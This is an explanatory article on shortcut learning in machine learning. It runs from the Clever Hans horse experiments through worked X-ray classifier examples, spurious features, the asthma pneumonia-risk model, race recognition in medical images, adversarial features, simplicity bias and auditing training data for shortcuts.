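# Right answers for the wrong reasons in machine learning: shortcut learning and Clever Hans predictors

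## What it means for a classifier to be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers rarely write its rules by hand. They give a learning algorithm many cases with the right answers, called training data, and the algorithm adjusts the program, which researchers call a model, until its answers mostly match. The algorithm can arrive at any rule that produces the right answers, including one unrelated to the question the developers had in mind. A model may report pneumonia because of a shadow on the lung, or because of a metal marker that radiographers lay on the film at a hospital with many pneumonia patients. Relying on the marker is a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. A Clever Hans predictor,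 named after a horse, is a model whose correct answers come from a shortcut.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse belonging to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who spent four years instructing him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. By 1904, visitors to von Osten's courtyard had seen him add, divide, handle fractions, give the weekday of a date, spell words and pick out the wrong note in a chord. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September of that year, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, looked for trick signals and found none. They were right that nobody was cheating. They did not claim that the horse could think, though many people thought they had.

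The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the matter that autumn, under Carl Stumpf of Berlin's Psychological Institute. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. His 1907 book, *Clever Hans*, reports 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number on a card in front of the horse. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of them. In 49 trials in which nobody else had seen the card, he was right in 8%. He tapped 14 when the card showed 8, and 8 when it showed 4. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. He got 29 right when the men repeated the tests knowing the result.

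So the horse needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that he needed to see it. He gave two correct answers in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and was correct in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. Pfungst eventually found that Hans was responding to the questioners' movements. When they leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, he began to tap, and when he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked very slightly upward and he stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Pfungst then deliberately made the upward movement at the wrong moment. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until Hans had tapped 14 times, and Hans stopped at 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

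Von Osten had rewarded right answers with carrots and bread. The pins, balls and spoken numbers changed from lesson to lesson, and in Pfungst's reconstruction only the jerk of von Osten's head consistently came before the reward. Von Osten had honestly tried to teach arithmetic, but he had taught the horse to watch his head. He had little chance of discovering this during the lessons because he kept strictly to his syllabus. Pfungst remarked that if von Osten had skipped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1,000, he would have found that Hans had no difficulty with any subject.

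Animal researchers still guard against the Clever Hans effect. Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012), in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, mention special apparatus that minimizes contact between animal and experimenter. As long as Hans's questioner knew the answer and stood in view, more correct answers in the courtyard would have been equally consistent with Hans calculating and with Hans reading the questioner's cues.

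### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

The same difficulty arises with classifiers, and an invented example makes it easy to quantify. Two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier. Hospital A contributes 1,000 films, 800 of them from patients with pneumonia. Hospital B contributes 1,000 films, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. Radiographers at each hospital place a small metal letter, A or B, in the corner of each film.

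The *label* is the right answer, ill or not ill, that comes with each film. A *feature* is any property of the input that might help to predict the label, such as a shadow on the lung or the metal letter. *Training* is when the algorithm adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce its errors on the labelled films. Before training, the developers randomly set aside some of the films as a *test set*, which the algorithm does not use. *Accuracy* is the share of cases that the model gets right.

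The rule "marker A means ill" is right about the 800 ill patients at hospital A and the 900 healthy ones at hospital B. That is 1,700 of 2,000, or 85%, although the rule uses no information about the lungs. (Answering "not ill" every time would score 55%.) Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of ill lungs and 20% of healthy ones. The rule "shadow means ill" does use the lungs, but it is right in only 1,600 cases, or 80%, so a developer who chooses the more accurate rule will choose the one based on the marker.

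Testing the model on held-out films from the same collection does not reveal that it relies on the marker. If the developers set aside 400 films at random, about 160 will come from ill patients at hospital A and about 180 from healthy patients at hospital B. The marker rule gets those 340 or so right, which is again about 85%. A test set can catch overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training cases and fails on new ones. But the marker goes with illness about as often in the test films as in the training films, because both come from the same collection. A bigger test set from that collection would only measure the 85% more precisely.

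In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy problem: telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would therefore classify every picture correctly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this, because rules that agree on every case from a source can't be distinguished using cases from that source.

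A change in the data that makes the rules disagree tells them apart, as Pfungst showed with a card nobody else had seen. Suppose hospital A starts to X-ray every patient on admission, and the share of ill patients among its films drops from 80% to 10%. Although the model hasn't changed, the marker rule is now correct for only about 100 of 1,000 patients at hospital A and still about 900 of 1,000 at hospital B, which is 50% overall. The shadow rule stays at 80%. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on a *distribution shift*.

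### Two definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues defined a shortcut as a rule that scores well on standard benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers compare models, but fails under harder tests or in real use. The definition grouped failures that researchers had treated as separate problems, and later work builds on it. However, it does little to explain what in the data makes a shortcut possible. It also relies on there being an intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves said that what counts as intended depends on who is judging.

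A more recent definition locates the trouble in the data. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, were concerned with predicting which optimisation algorithm suits which problem, but their definition carries over to X-rays. Split the input into a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s*, and write *y* for the label. Two conditions must hold:

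- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*)
- in use, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*)

P(*y* | *c*) is the probability of the label *y* given only the core feature *c*. The spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not when the model is in use. In shortcut learning, a model relies on the spurious feature.

The hospital numbers easily satisfy the training condition. Of all the films with the shadow, 77% come from ill patients, but the share is 94% at hospital A (640 of 680) and 31% at hospital B (80 of 260). By the standard used in training, the learning algorithm makes no mistake in using the marker, because the marker adds information that the shadow alone doesn't provide. The condition on use holds if the model is then used at hospitals where the marker is unrelated to how many patients are ill.

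Tanaka and colleagues found the same reversal in their field. They compared a model that had access to every feature with one restricted to features that stay the same when the problems are rescaled in a certain way. They scored predictions by R², where 1 is perfect. On ordinary test problems, the unrestricted model scored 0.85 and the restricted one 0.45. The rescaling does not affect how the optimisation algorithms behave, so it should not make a sound predictor less accurate. On rescaled problems, however, the unrestricted model's score dropped to 0.23, while the restricted model's stayed at 0.45.

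Under the formal definition, the marker is not a spurious feature if the classifier is only ever used at hospitals A and B and their mix of patients never changes, because the marker then stays informative. Many doctors would still refuse to diagnose anyone by the letter on the film. An *illegitimate feature* is a property that the people responsible have ruled out as a ground for the decision, whether or not it is spurious. Statistics can establish that a feature has stopped predicting, but people have to decide whether it should count, and that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to classify them by habitat.

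### Rival names

Researchers use several other terms for this problem, often loosely. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the data, whether or not a model uses it. For Steinmann and colleagues, a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on such a pattern. Some of these patterns exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The hospital marker is closer to this second kind. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) associate the word "spurious" with instability, because such correlations tend to change when real-world data shift.

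In causal inference, a *confounder* is strictly a common cause of two things that makes them go together. If poor housing around hospital A makes people ill and also leads them to go to that hospital, then housing confounds the marker and the illness. If doctors instead send patients to hospital A because they already have pneumonia, the illness determines the hospital, which determines the marker, and there is no common cause. The marker works as a shortcut just as well in this case, but a search for confounders alone would miss it. Machine-learning papers often call the marker itself the confounder, a usage that Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

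*Leakage* means that the training or test data contain information about the answer that won't be available when the model is used. A doctor's pencil note on the film, made after the diagnosis, is leakage that the model could learn to use as a shortcut. Including films of the same patient in both the training set and the test set is also leakage, and it inflates the test score even if the model has not learned a shortcut.

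Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name *Clever Hans effect* for cases such as a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a photographer's tag. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020) describes the observer's error in such cases as tacitly assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. A score on a set of cases is evidence of an ability only if a simpler strategy could not have achieved the same score.

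### Reasons, grounds and accountability

So far the objection to the marker has been that it will become unreliable when circumstances change. "Right for the wrong reason" also expresses a different objection, which a distinction from philosophy helps explain. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision and can justify it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the decision-maker actually based the decision on.

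An example that goes back to Immanuel Kant shows how a normative reason for an act can differ from the reason that moves someone to do it. A shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change, but only because a reputation for cheating would lose him customers. The fact that the money belongs to the customer is a normative reason to hand it over, but it isn't what moves him. He acts *in accordance with* that reason without acting *for* it. He might therefore shortchange a tourist on the last day of her holiday. Suppose, though, that no tourist ever visits his village, and he gives the correct change for forty years. Nobody loses any money, but he still never gave the change because he owed it. Similarly, the marker rule is reliable in two hospitals that never change, but it is still open to objection.

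Philosophers dispute whether a program can have a motivating reason, so this section uses the word "ground" instead. A classifier's ground is whatever feature made the difference to its output. We can ask whether that feature was acceptable without assuming that the program has motives.

People and institutions have a duty, called *answerability*, to give the grounds of a decision to those entitled to ask. An *accountability failure* occurs when nobody can truthfully give those people acceptable grounds. Suppose a patient at hospital A has pneumonia. The model relies on the marker and reports that she is ill, the hospital treats her, and she recovers. Later she asks why the doctors thought it was pneumonia. If the radiologist merely passed on the model's output, the hospital cannot truthfully give the acceptable answer, "there was a shadow on your lung." The true answer is "your film had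 the letter A on it," which no patient should have to accept, and the hospital cannot give even that answer if nobody has examined what the model responds to. If the radiologist had instead read the film herself and decided on the basis of the shadow, she could truthfully tell the patient so. There would then be no accountability failure, even if the model had given the same output on the same bad ground.

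## Deciding which features a model may rely on

The hospital in the last example could fail its patient only because a diagnosis may rest on a lung shadow but not on a metal letter. Anyone who wants to rid the classifier of shortcuts must first decide which features it may use. A test for reliance on the metal letter changes the letter and leaves the rest of the film alone, and a training penalty discourages the use of a particular feature, so both require that decision to have been made.

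The training data do not determine which features a model may rely on. In the pooled films, the marker and the shadow both correlate with the label, and the marker does so more strongly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many rules fit any fixed training set perfectly, so developers always want something more than a good fit. To find out what else they want, Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but only 12 of the papers relied on causation. Far more treated a correlation as spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that "spurious"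 usually expresses a judgement about what a model is for.

Causation would not distinguish the marker from the shadow anyway, because illness can cause both. A non-causal correlation can also be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

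### Three objections to a feature

A doctor might refuse to diagnose from the marker for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different test. The marker may be *unreliable*, because its correlation with the label will not hold. It may be *uninformative for the purpose*, because it repeats what the doctor already knows. Or it may be *impermissible*, meaning that it should not count even if it predicts perfectly.

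Before testing whether a feature is unreliable, the people responsible have to say where, on whom and for how long they will use the model. No feature stays predictive under every conceivable change, because some changes would break its link to the label, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which changes they have in mind. Once the conditions are written down, one can ask why the feature is correlated with the label and whether that cause will persist. The marker predicts illness because of hospital A's admission policy, which a manager can change quickly. Biological links can be fragile too, as when biomarkers tend to occur together in tumours and a model infers one from signs of another.

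A feature is uninformative if it no longer helps once what the user knows is held fixed. A convenient measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Across the pooled films, the marker alone has an AUC of 0.85. Within each hospital, every film carries the same letter, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. A doctor knows which hospital she works in, so the marker doesn't help her distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

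Real medical records contain subtler cases. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. The researchers' explanation is that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy. A doctor who consults such a model is therefore partly getting her own impression back. Lisa van der Linden, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, recounts a similar finding by Winkler and colleagues about skin cancer. Dermatologists mark the skin beside worrying lesions with violet ink, and a model flagged inked skin as malignant far more often. A flag based on the ink is worthless as a second opinion for the dermatologist who drew the mark. But an administrator who plans beds and has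 never met the patients might learn something from either feature, so the test for whether a model may rely on a feature has to specify who will use the model.

A thought experiment can test whether relying on a feature is impermissible. Suppose the feature predicted the label perfectly, everywhere and permanently, and the user did not already know this. If someone would still object to the model using it, no further data can answer the objection. Bell and Wang's examples include image generators that return men when asked for a picture of a CEO. Most CEOs of large American companies are men, so the correlation is real and fairly stable, but people may still refuse to let a system reproduce it. Discrimination law requires some refusals of this kind.

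### The hospital marker and the local rate of disease

There is an argument for letting the model use the marker, however. Pneumonia is more common among the patients X-rayed at hospital A, and a competent doctor takes the local rate of a disease into account. Bell and Wang discuss a real pneumonia classifier, trained by Zech and colleagues on X-rays from American hospitals, that had learned to detect a metal token placed by technicians. The token also helped predict how common the disease was.

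The figures partly support the defender. A shadow means pneumonia 94% of the time at hospital A but only 31% at hospital B, so a model that ignored the difference would misjudge the probability of pneumonia at both hospitals.

But the letter is a poor way to convey the rate. If hospital A's rate drops to 10%, a shadow there also means a 31% chance of illness, while a model that has learned the letter still outputs 94%. Even if the rate doesn't change, a doctor using the model may count it twice. At hospital A, she already expects four ill patients for every healthy one. The shadow is four times as common on ill lungs as on healthy ones, so it raises the odds to sixteen to one, which is the model's 94%. If she treats those odds as fresh evidence from the film, she multiplies them by her own four to one and gets sixty-four to one, or 98%.

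So the hospital can accept the local rate as evidence and still reject the letter. Staff could enter the rate separately and keep it up to date. Or the model could report only how strongly the film itself points to pneumonia, here four to one, and the doctor could combine that with what she knows about her patients. The second option suits a tool meant to give an independent reading of the film.

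### Asthma and survival

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods produced readable rules, including one that predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

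No ordinary test would have counted the rule as an error, because it was true of the records and would have been true at any other hospital that treated asthmatic patients the same way. It would have failed once hospitals acted on it. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because the model rated her low-risk would have taken away the care that made her risk low. A test of reliability therefore has to account for the changes people will make in response to the model.

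The problem arose because the records showed who died after receiving the usual care, whereas the doctor needed to know who would die without a hospital bed. An insurer does want to know who will die after the usual care. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

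The asthma example also shows that a list of allowed and forbidden features is too crude. Asthma is a good reason to worry about a patient with pneumonia, but the model used it to lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs: deleting the asthma term, or having an expert change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deletion is simpler, but it leaves the model without a factor that doctors know to be dangerous.

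The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records. Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single visible weight, had 0.77. The researchers knew how to correct the network for asthma, but they rejected it because they could not see what else it had learned. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. They preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, because they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

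Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 of these patients to build and test a model that people can inspect one feature at a time. It did slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they proposed to edit the model only if further investigation confirmed this. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, says that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well, but nobody knew because the rule-learning method had not produced a rule about it. Experts can't judge a pattern that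 nobody has noticed, so any list of grounds has to stay open to additions.

### Race in X-rays

Race may be a reliable feature and still be an unacceptable one for a model to use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task generally thought impossible for radiologists. The networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from collections they had not trained on.

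The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Networks kept their accuracy on films filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction from heart ultrasound generalized poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between the groups.

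Developers therefore probably can't remove race from the input of a chest X-ray model. If they decide that the model may not rely on race, they have to state that rule in terms of the model's decisions, and they need a record of patients' race to check it. For this reason, Gichoya and colleagues recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible, and that developers audit performance by race, sex and age.

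This evidence shows that race is available to a model that diagnoses disease, but not that the model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities, yet they write that models appear to use their ability to detect race to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not support that claim about use.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines the usual argument that a model uses race to detect disease. A researcher takes a network trained to detect disease, replaces its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, and keeps the rest frozen. If the new layer succeeds, the network's internal features contain information about race. This is necessary for showing that the network uses race, but not sufficient, as the paper illustrates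 with a toy example. Crosses and circles, some blue and some orange, are scattered over a plane so that working out either colour or shape takes both coordinates, combined differently for each. A model that sorts by colour has to keep both coordinates, so a new last layer can recover the shape perfectly, although shape played no part in the sorting.

*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* applied the same kind of test to three models that estimate breast density from mammograms. Race could be recovered from all three with AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the training data included patients of more than one race. A model trained on patients of only one race can't have learned to link race with density.

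*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about race, age and sex in disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and argues that this leads to gaps in performance between groups. But gaps can have other causes. Glocker and colleagues set one model's cut-off so that it wrongly cleared 20% of patients who had an abnormality on their film. Among Black patients the figure was 23%, but it fell to 20% when they resampled the test films so that the groups matched in age and disease rates. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a difference remained after resampling, with the model catching 72% of cases among Black patients, 78% among White patients and 80% among Asian patients. The composition of the test set explains some of the disparity, and the rest could come from use of race or from something else. A hospital can rule out the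 use of race without settling this question, because the decision doesn't depend on what any particular model does.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Asthma and race are features that people can name, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image classifiers also rely on truly predictive patterns that people cannot see. Their evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model fail. In a well-known case, a model labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the panda looked the same to people. Many researchers had attributed such errors to noise that the model had picked up from its training set.

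Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature *f* as a function that assigns a number to every input *x*, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label *y* is +1 or −1. They then distinguish two properties:

- *f* is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label
- *f* is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input

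A useful feature that is not robust predicts well on ordinary images, but an adversary can turn it against the label.

To test whether such features predict anything, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They took each image, say of a dog, and picked another category at random, say "cat". They altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". Because the labels were chosen at random, the visible content of the images was almost useless for predicting them. A new classifier trained on these images still did well on unaltered test images with correct labels. It could have learned this only from the invisible patterns, so those patterns must also predict the right categories in ordinary photographs.

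The result does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention some that exploit no predictive feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of network weights. But the result is still a reason not to call a feature "spurious" just because it looks meaningless to humans.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects the finding to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect only the greenness to continue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has fitted us to notice properties that were useful to our ancestors. This gives us some reason to trust properties that seem natural to us, but it doesn't show that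 no others would work. A neural network, which has no such ancestry, might pick out properties that we cannot perceive but that carry over to new cases just as well. Buckner suggests that this could help explain why networks have succeeded at predicting how proteins fold.

Buckner also suggests that some of the invisible patterns may be artefacts of the way neural networks process data. They would then resemble a lens flare in a photograph, which is a reliable sign of a bright light even though the camera produces it and it is not an object in the scene. Artefacts can be useful for prediction, although scientists usually regard them as obstacles to theory. Buckner therefore asks for a systematic theory of artefacts in deep learning, to tell them apart from real properties that humans cannot perceive. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly distinguishes two kinds of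 fragile feature. Some respond to small patterns bound up with visible ones, while others respond to artefacts in the dataset that are unrelated to anything visible. The hospital marker resembles these dataset artefacts, except that people can see it.

Predictive power counters only the objection that a feature is unreliable. It does so only partly, because Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifier on the original test set, and the marker rule scores 85% on that kind of test. An invisible pattern in a chest X-ray might come from early disease, the scanner or the patient's race, and any of these could predict the label. Accuracy does not settle whether the doctor already knows the fact behind the pattern, or whether that fact may count in the decision.

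It would be a mistake to forbid every feature that a person would not use, because diagnostic models are meant partly to detect what doctors miss. Whether a model may rely on a feature that nobody can explain depends largely on who will ask for reasons. A chemist can accept a protein structure predicted from an inscrutable pattern and then check it in a laboratory, but a patient who asks why her doctors suspected pneumonia is entitled to a reason that somebody can state.

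### Making and recording the decision

The institution that will answer for the diagnoses should decide which features the model may rely on, and a named person there should sign the decision. That person needs help from radiographers, who know why there is a letter on the film, from doctors, who know what they have already learned before they consult the model, and from patients, who can say which grounds for a diagnosis they would refuse to accept. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests a model has to pass. Such parties should also help choose the features, because the tests depend on that choice.

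The record should open with the purpose: who will use the model, for which decision, knowing what beforehand, and what will happen to the patient as a result. Then it takes the features one by one. For the invented classifier, used as a second reading of the film, it might look like this:

| Feature | Will the link hold? | Does it add to what the doctor knows? | May it count? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
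| Lung shadow | Yes, with films of similar quality | Yes, as a second reading | Yes | Allowed, as a sign of illness only |
| Hospital letter | No, it depends on admission policy | No | No | Forbidden |
| Local rate of pneumonia | Only if staff keep it up to date | No | Yes | Left to the doctor |
| Patient's race | Possibly | No | No | Forbidden; keep the data for audits |
| Pattern nobody can identify | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided | Forbidden until someone investigates |

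The last row sets the default for patterns found after training, like the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia records. A stricter or looser default may suit other tasks, but the group should choose it before anyone has an accurate model to defend.

When experts disagree, they should first work out which objection divides them. If they differ over whether the link between a feature and the outcome will hold, they can look for evidence, as Caruana and colleagues proposed to do by investigating how hospitals had treated patients with chest pain. If they differ over what the doctor already knows, they often have different users in mind, and a more exact statement of purpose may settle the dispute. Disagreement over what the model may take into account is harder, because more data won't resolve it. The developers can train the model with and without the disputed feature and report how many patients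 each version misses, so that everyone knows the effect of prohibiting it. The person who signs off then has to choose, and should record the reasons, the dissenting view and a date to revisit the question.

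## Checking the training data for shortcuts

Ordinary training rewards any feature that reduces the model's errors, so forbidding the hospital letter has no effect. Developers can identify some of the risk of shortcuts before training by examining the data, but they first need to know which predictive features a network is likely to learn.

### Why networks learn simple features first

A neural network passes its input through layers of small units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the current error. A feature that the network can exploit after a small change in the weights reduces the error early in training. Once the network gets most cases right, little error remains, so further training does little to teach it features that are harder to compute.

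The tendency to learn simple rules is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the two categories using that feature alone. For instance, a single cut between light and dark separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. A rule based on shape would work almost always but needs a more complicated boundary. In the artificial data, the simple feature needed one cut. The complex features alternated between the categories in five or seven bands, so they needed four or six cuts. Each feature on its own gave the right label every time.

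The researchers then shuffled the values of a feature among the cases, which broke its link with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the trained networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once left the networks' answers unchanged, even in a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could have used the complex features, because they learned them perfectly when the simple one was absent. Images gave the same result. Each picture had either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

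In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new cases. So simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on data just like the training data.

These datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their conclusions hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that such demonstrations had relied on partly artificial data because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. They defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one layer of units between input and output. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain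 no obvious shortcut, because one group's cases may be more complex for the model than another's. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that the simple features networks pick up in real images include colour casts, background textures and watermarks, which are much like the hospital letter.

### Predictivity and availability

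In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They created data with two features, a core feature and a shortcut, and varied predictivity and availability separately. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale in the input.

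When two features are both informative, even an ideal classifier may use the weaker one. The researchers therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut feature, and counted only a network's reliance beyond that as bias. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. They also relied too much on the shortcut feature when it was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in scale. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in networks whose units only add up weighted inputs.

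The paper also derives an approximate rule for very wide networks with one layer of "ReLU" units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* · *μ*, where *a* is the feature's scale and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the weaker feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The rule gives the direction of the bias in an idealised network, so it is not a suitable basis for forecasting what a particular X-ray model will learn.

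The size of a feature in an image affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They also tested photographs in which a bird and its background indicated different labels. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

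A small letter in the corner of a film should be easy for a network to learn, because it has the same shape and roughly the same position on every film from a hospital. Its size alone suggests that it is harmless, though, so developers should measure how easily a network can read it.

### How much the letter tells about the diagnosis

An *attribute* is anything recorded about a film, such as the hospital, the machine or the patient's age. Checking for shortcuts means asking how well each attribute predicts the label and how easily a model can read it from the image, since a shortcut must be both predictive and readable. A hospital name in an administrative file can't mislead a model that sees only the film, unless the films also differ between hospitals. A letter that is easy to see but equally common on films of ill and healthy patients doesn't help a model predict illness.

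*Mutual information* answers the first question. It is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a share *p* of patients is ill, the uncertainty about a patient is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Of the 2,000 pooled films, 900 come from ill patients, so *p* is 0.45 and the uncertainty is 0.993 bits. Among the films marked A, *p* is 0.8 and the uncertainty falls to 0.722 bits. Among those marked B, *p* is 0.1 and it falls to 0.469. Each letter appears on half the films, so the average uncertainty once the letter is known is 0.595 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

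0.993 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits

The same calculation for the lung shadow gives 0.28 bits. A model that already uses the shadow would still gain 0.27 bits from the letter, so training would still favor using the letter as well.

If the same proportion of each hospital's patients were ill, the letter would have zero mutual information with illness. Developers can sometimes arrange this by collecting more films or by giving some films more weight in training.

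### Whether a model can read the hospital from the film

To answer the second question, developers can train a separate network to predict the hospital from the film. High accuracy would not prove that the films reveal the hospital, because the network may be recognising the disease instead. Suppose the films carried no letters and looked the same at both hospitals, and the network could only recognise pneumonia. By answering "A" for every ill patient and "B" for every healthy one, it would still name the right hospital for 1,700 of the 2,000 films, or 85%. Developers can avoid this mistake by running the test separately on ill and healthy patients, because recognising pneumonia does not help to identify the hospital within either group.

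*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with photographs of skin lesions. The researchers invented an artefact and recorded it more often for malignant lesions than for benign ones, without altering the images. When the link with malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted this non-existent artefact well above chance. Once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis, the artefact no longer appeared to be visible in the images.

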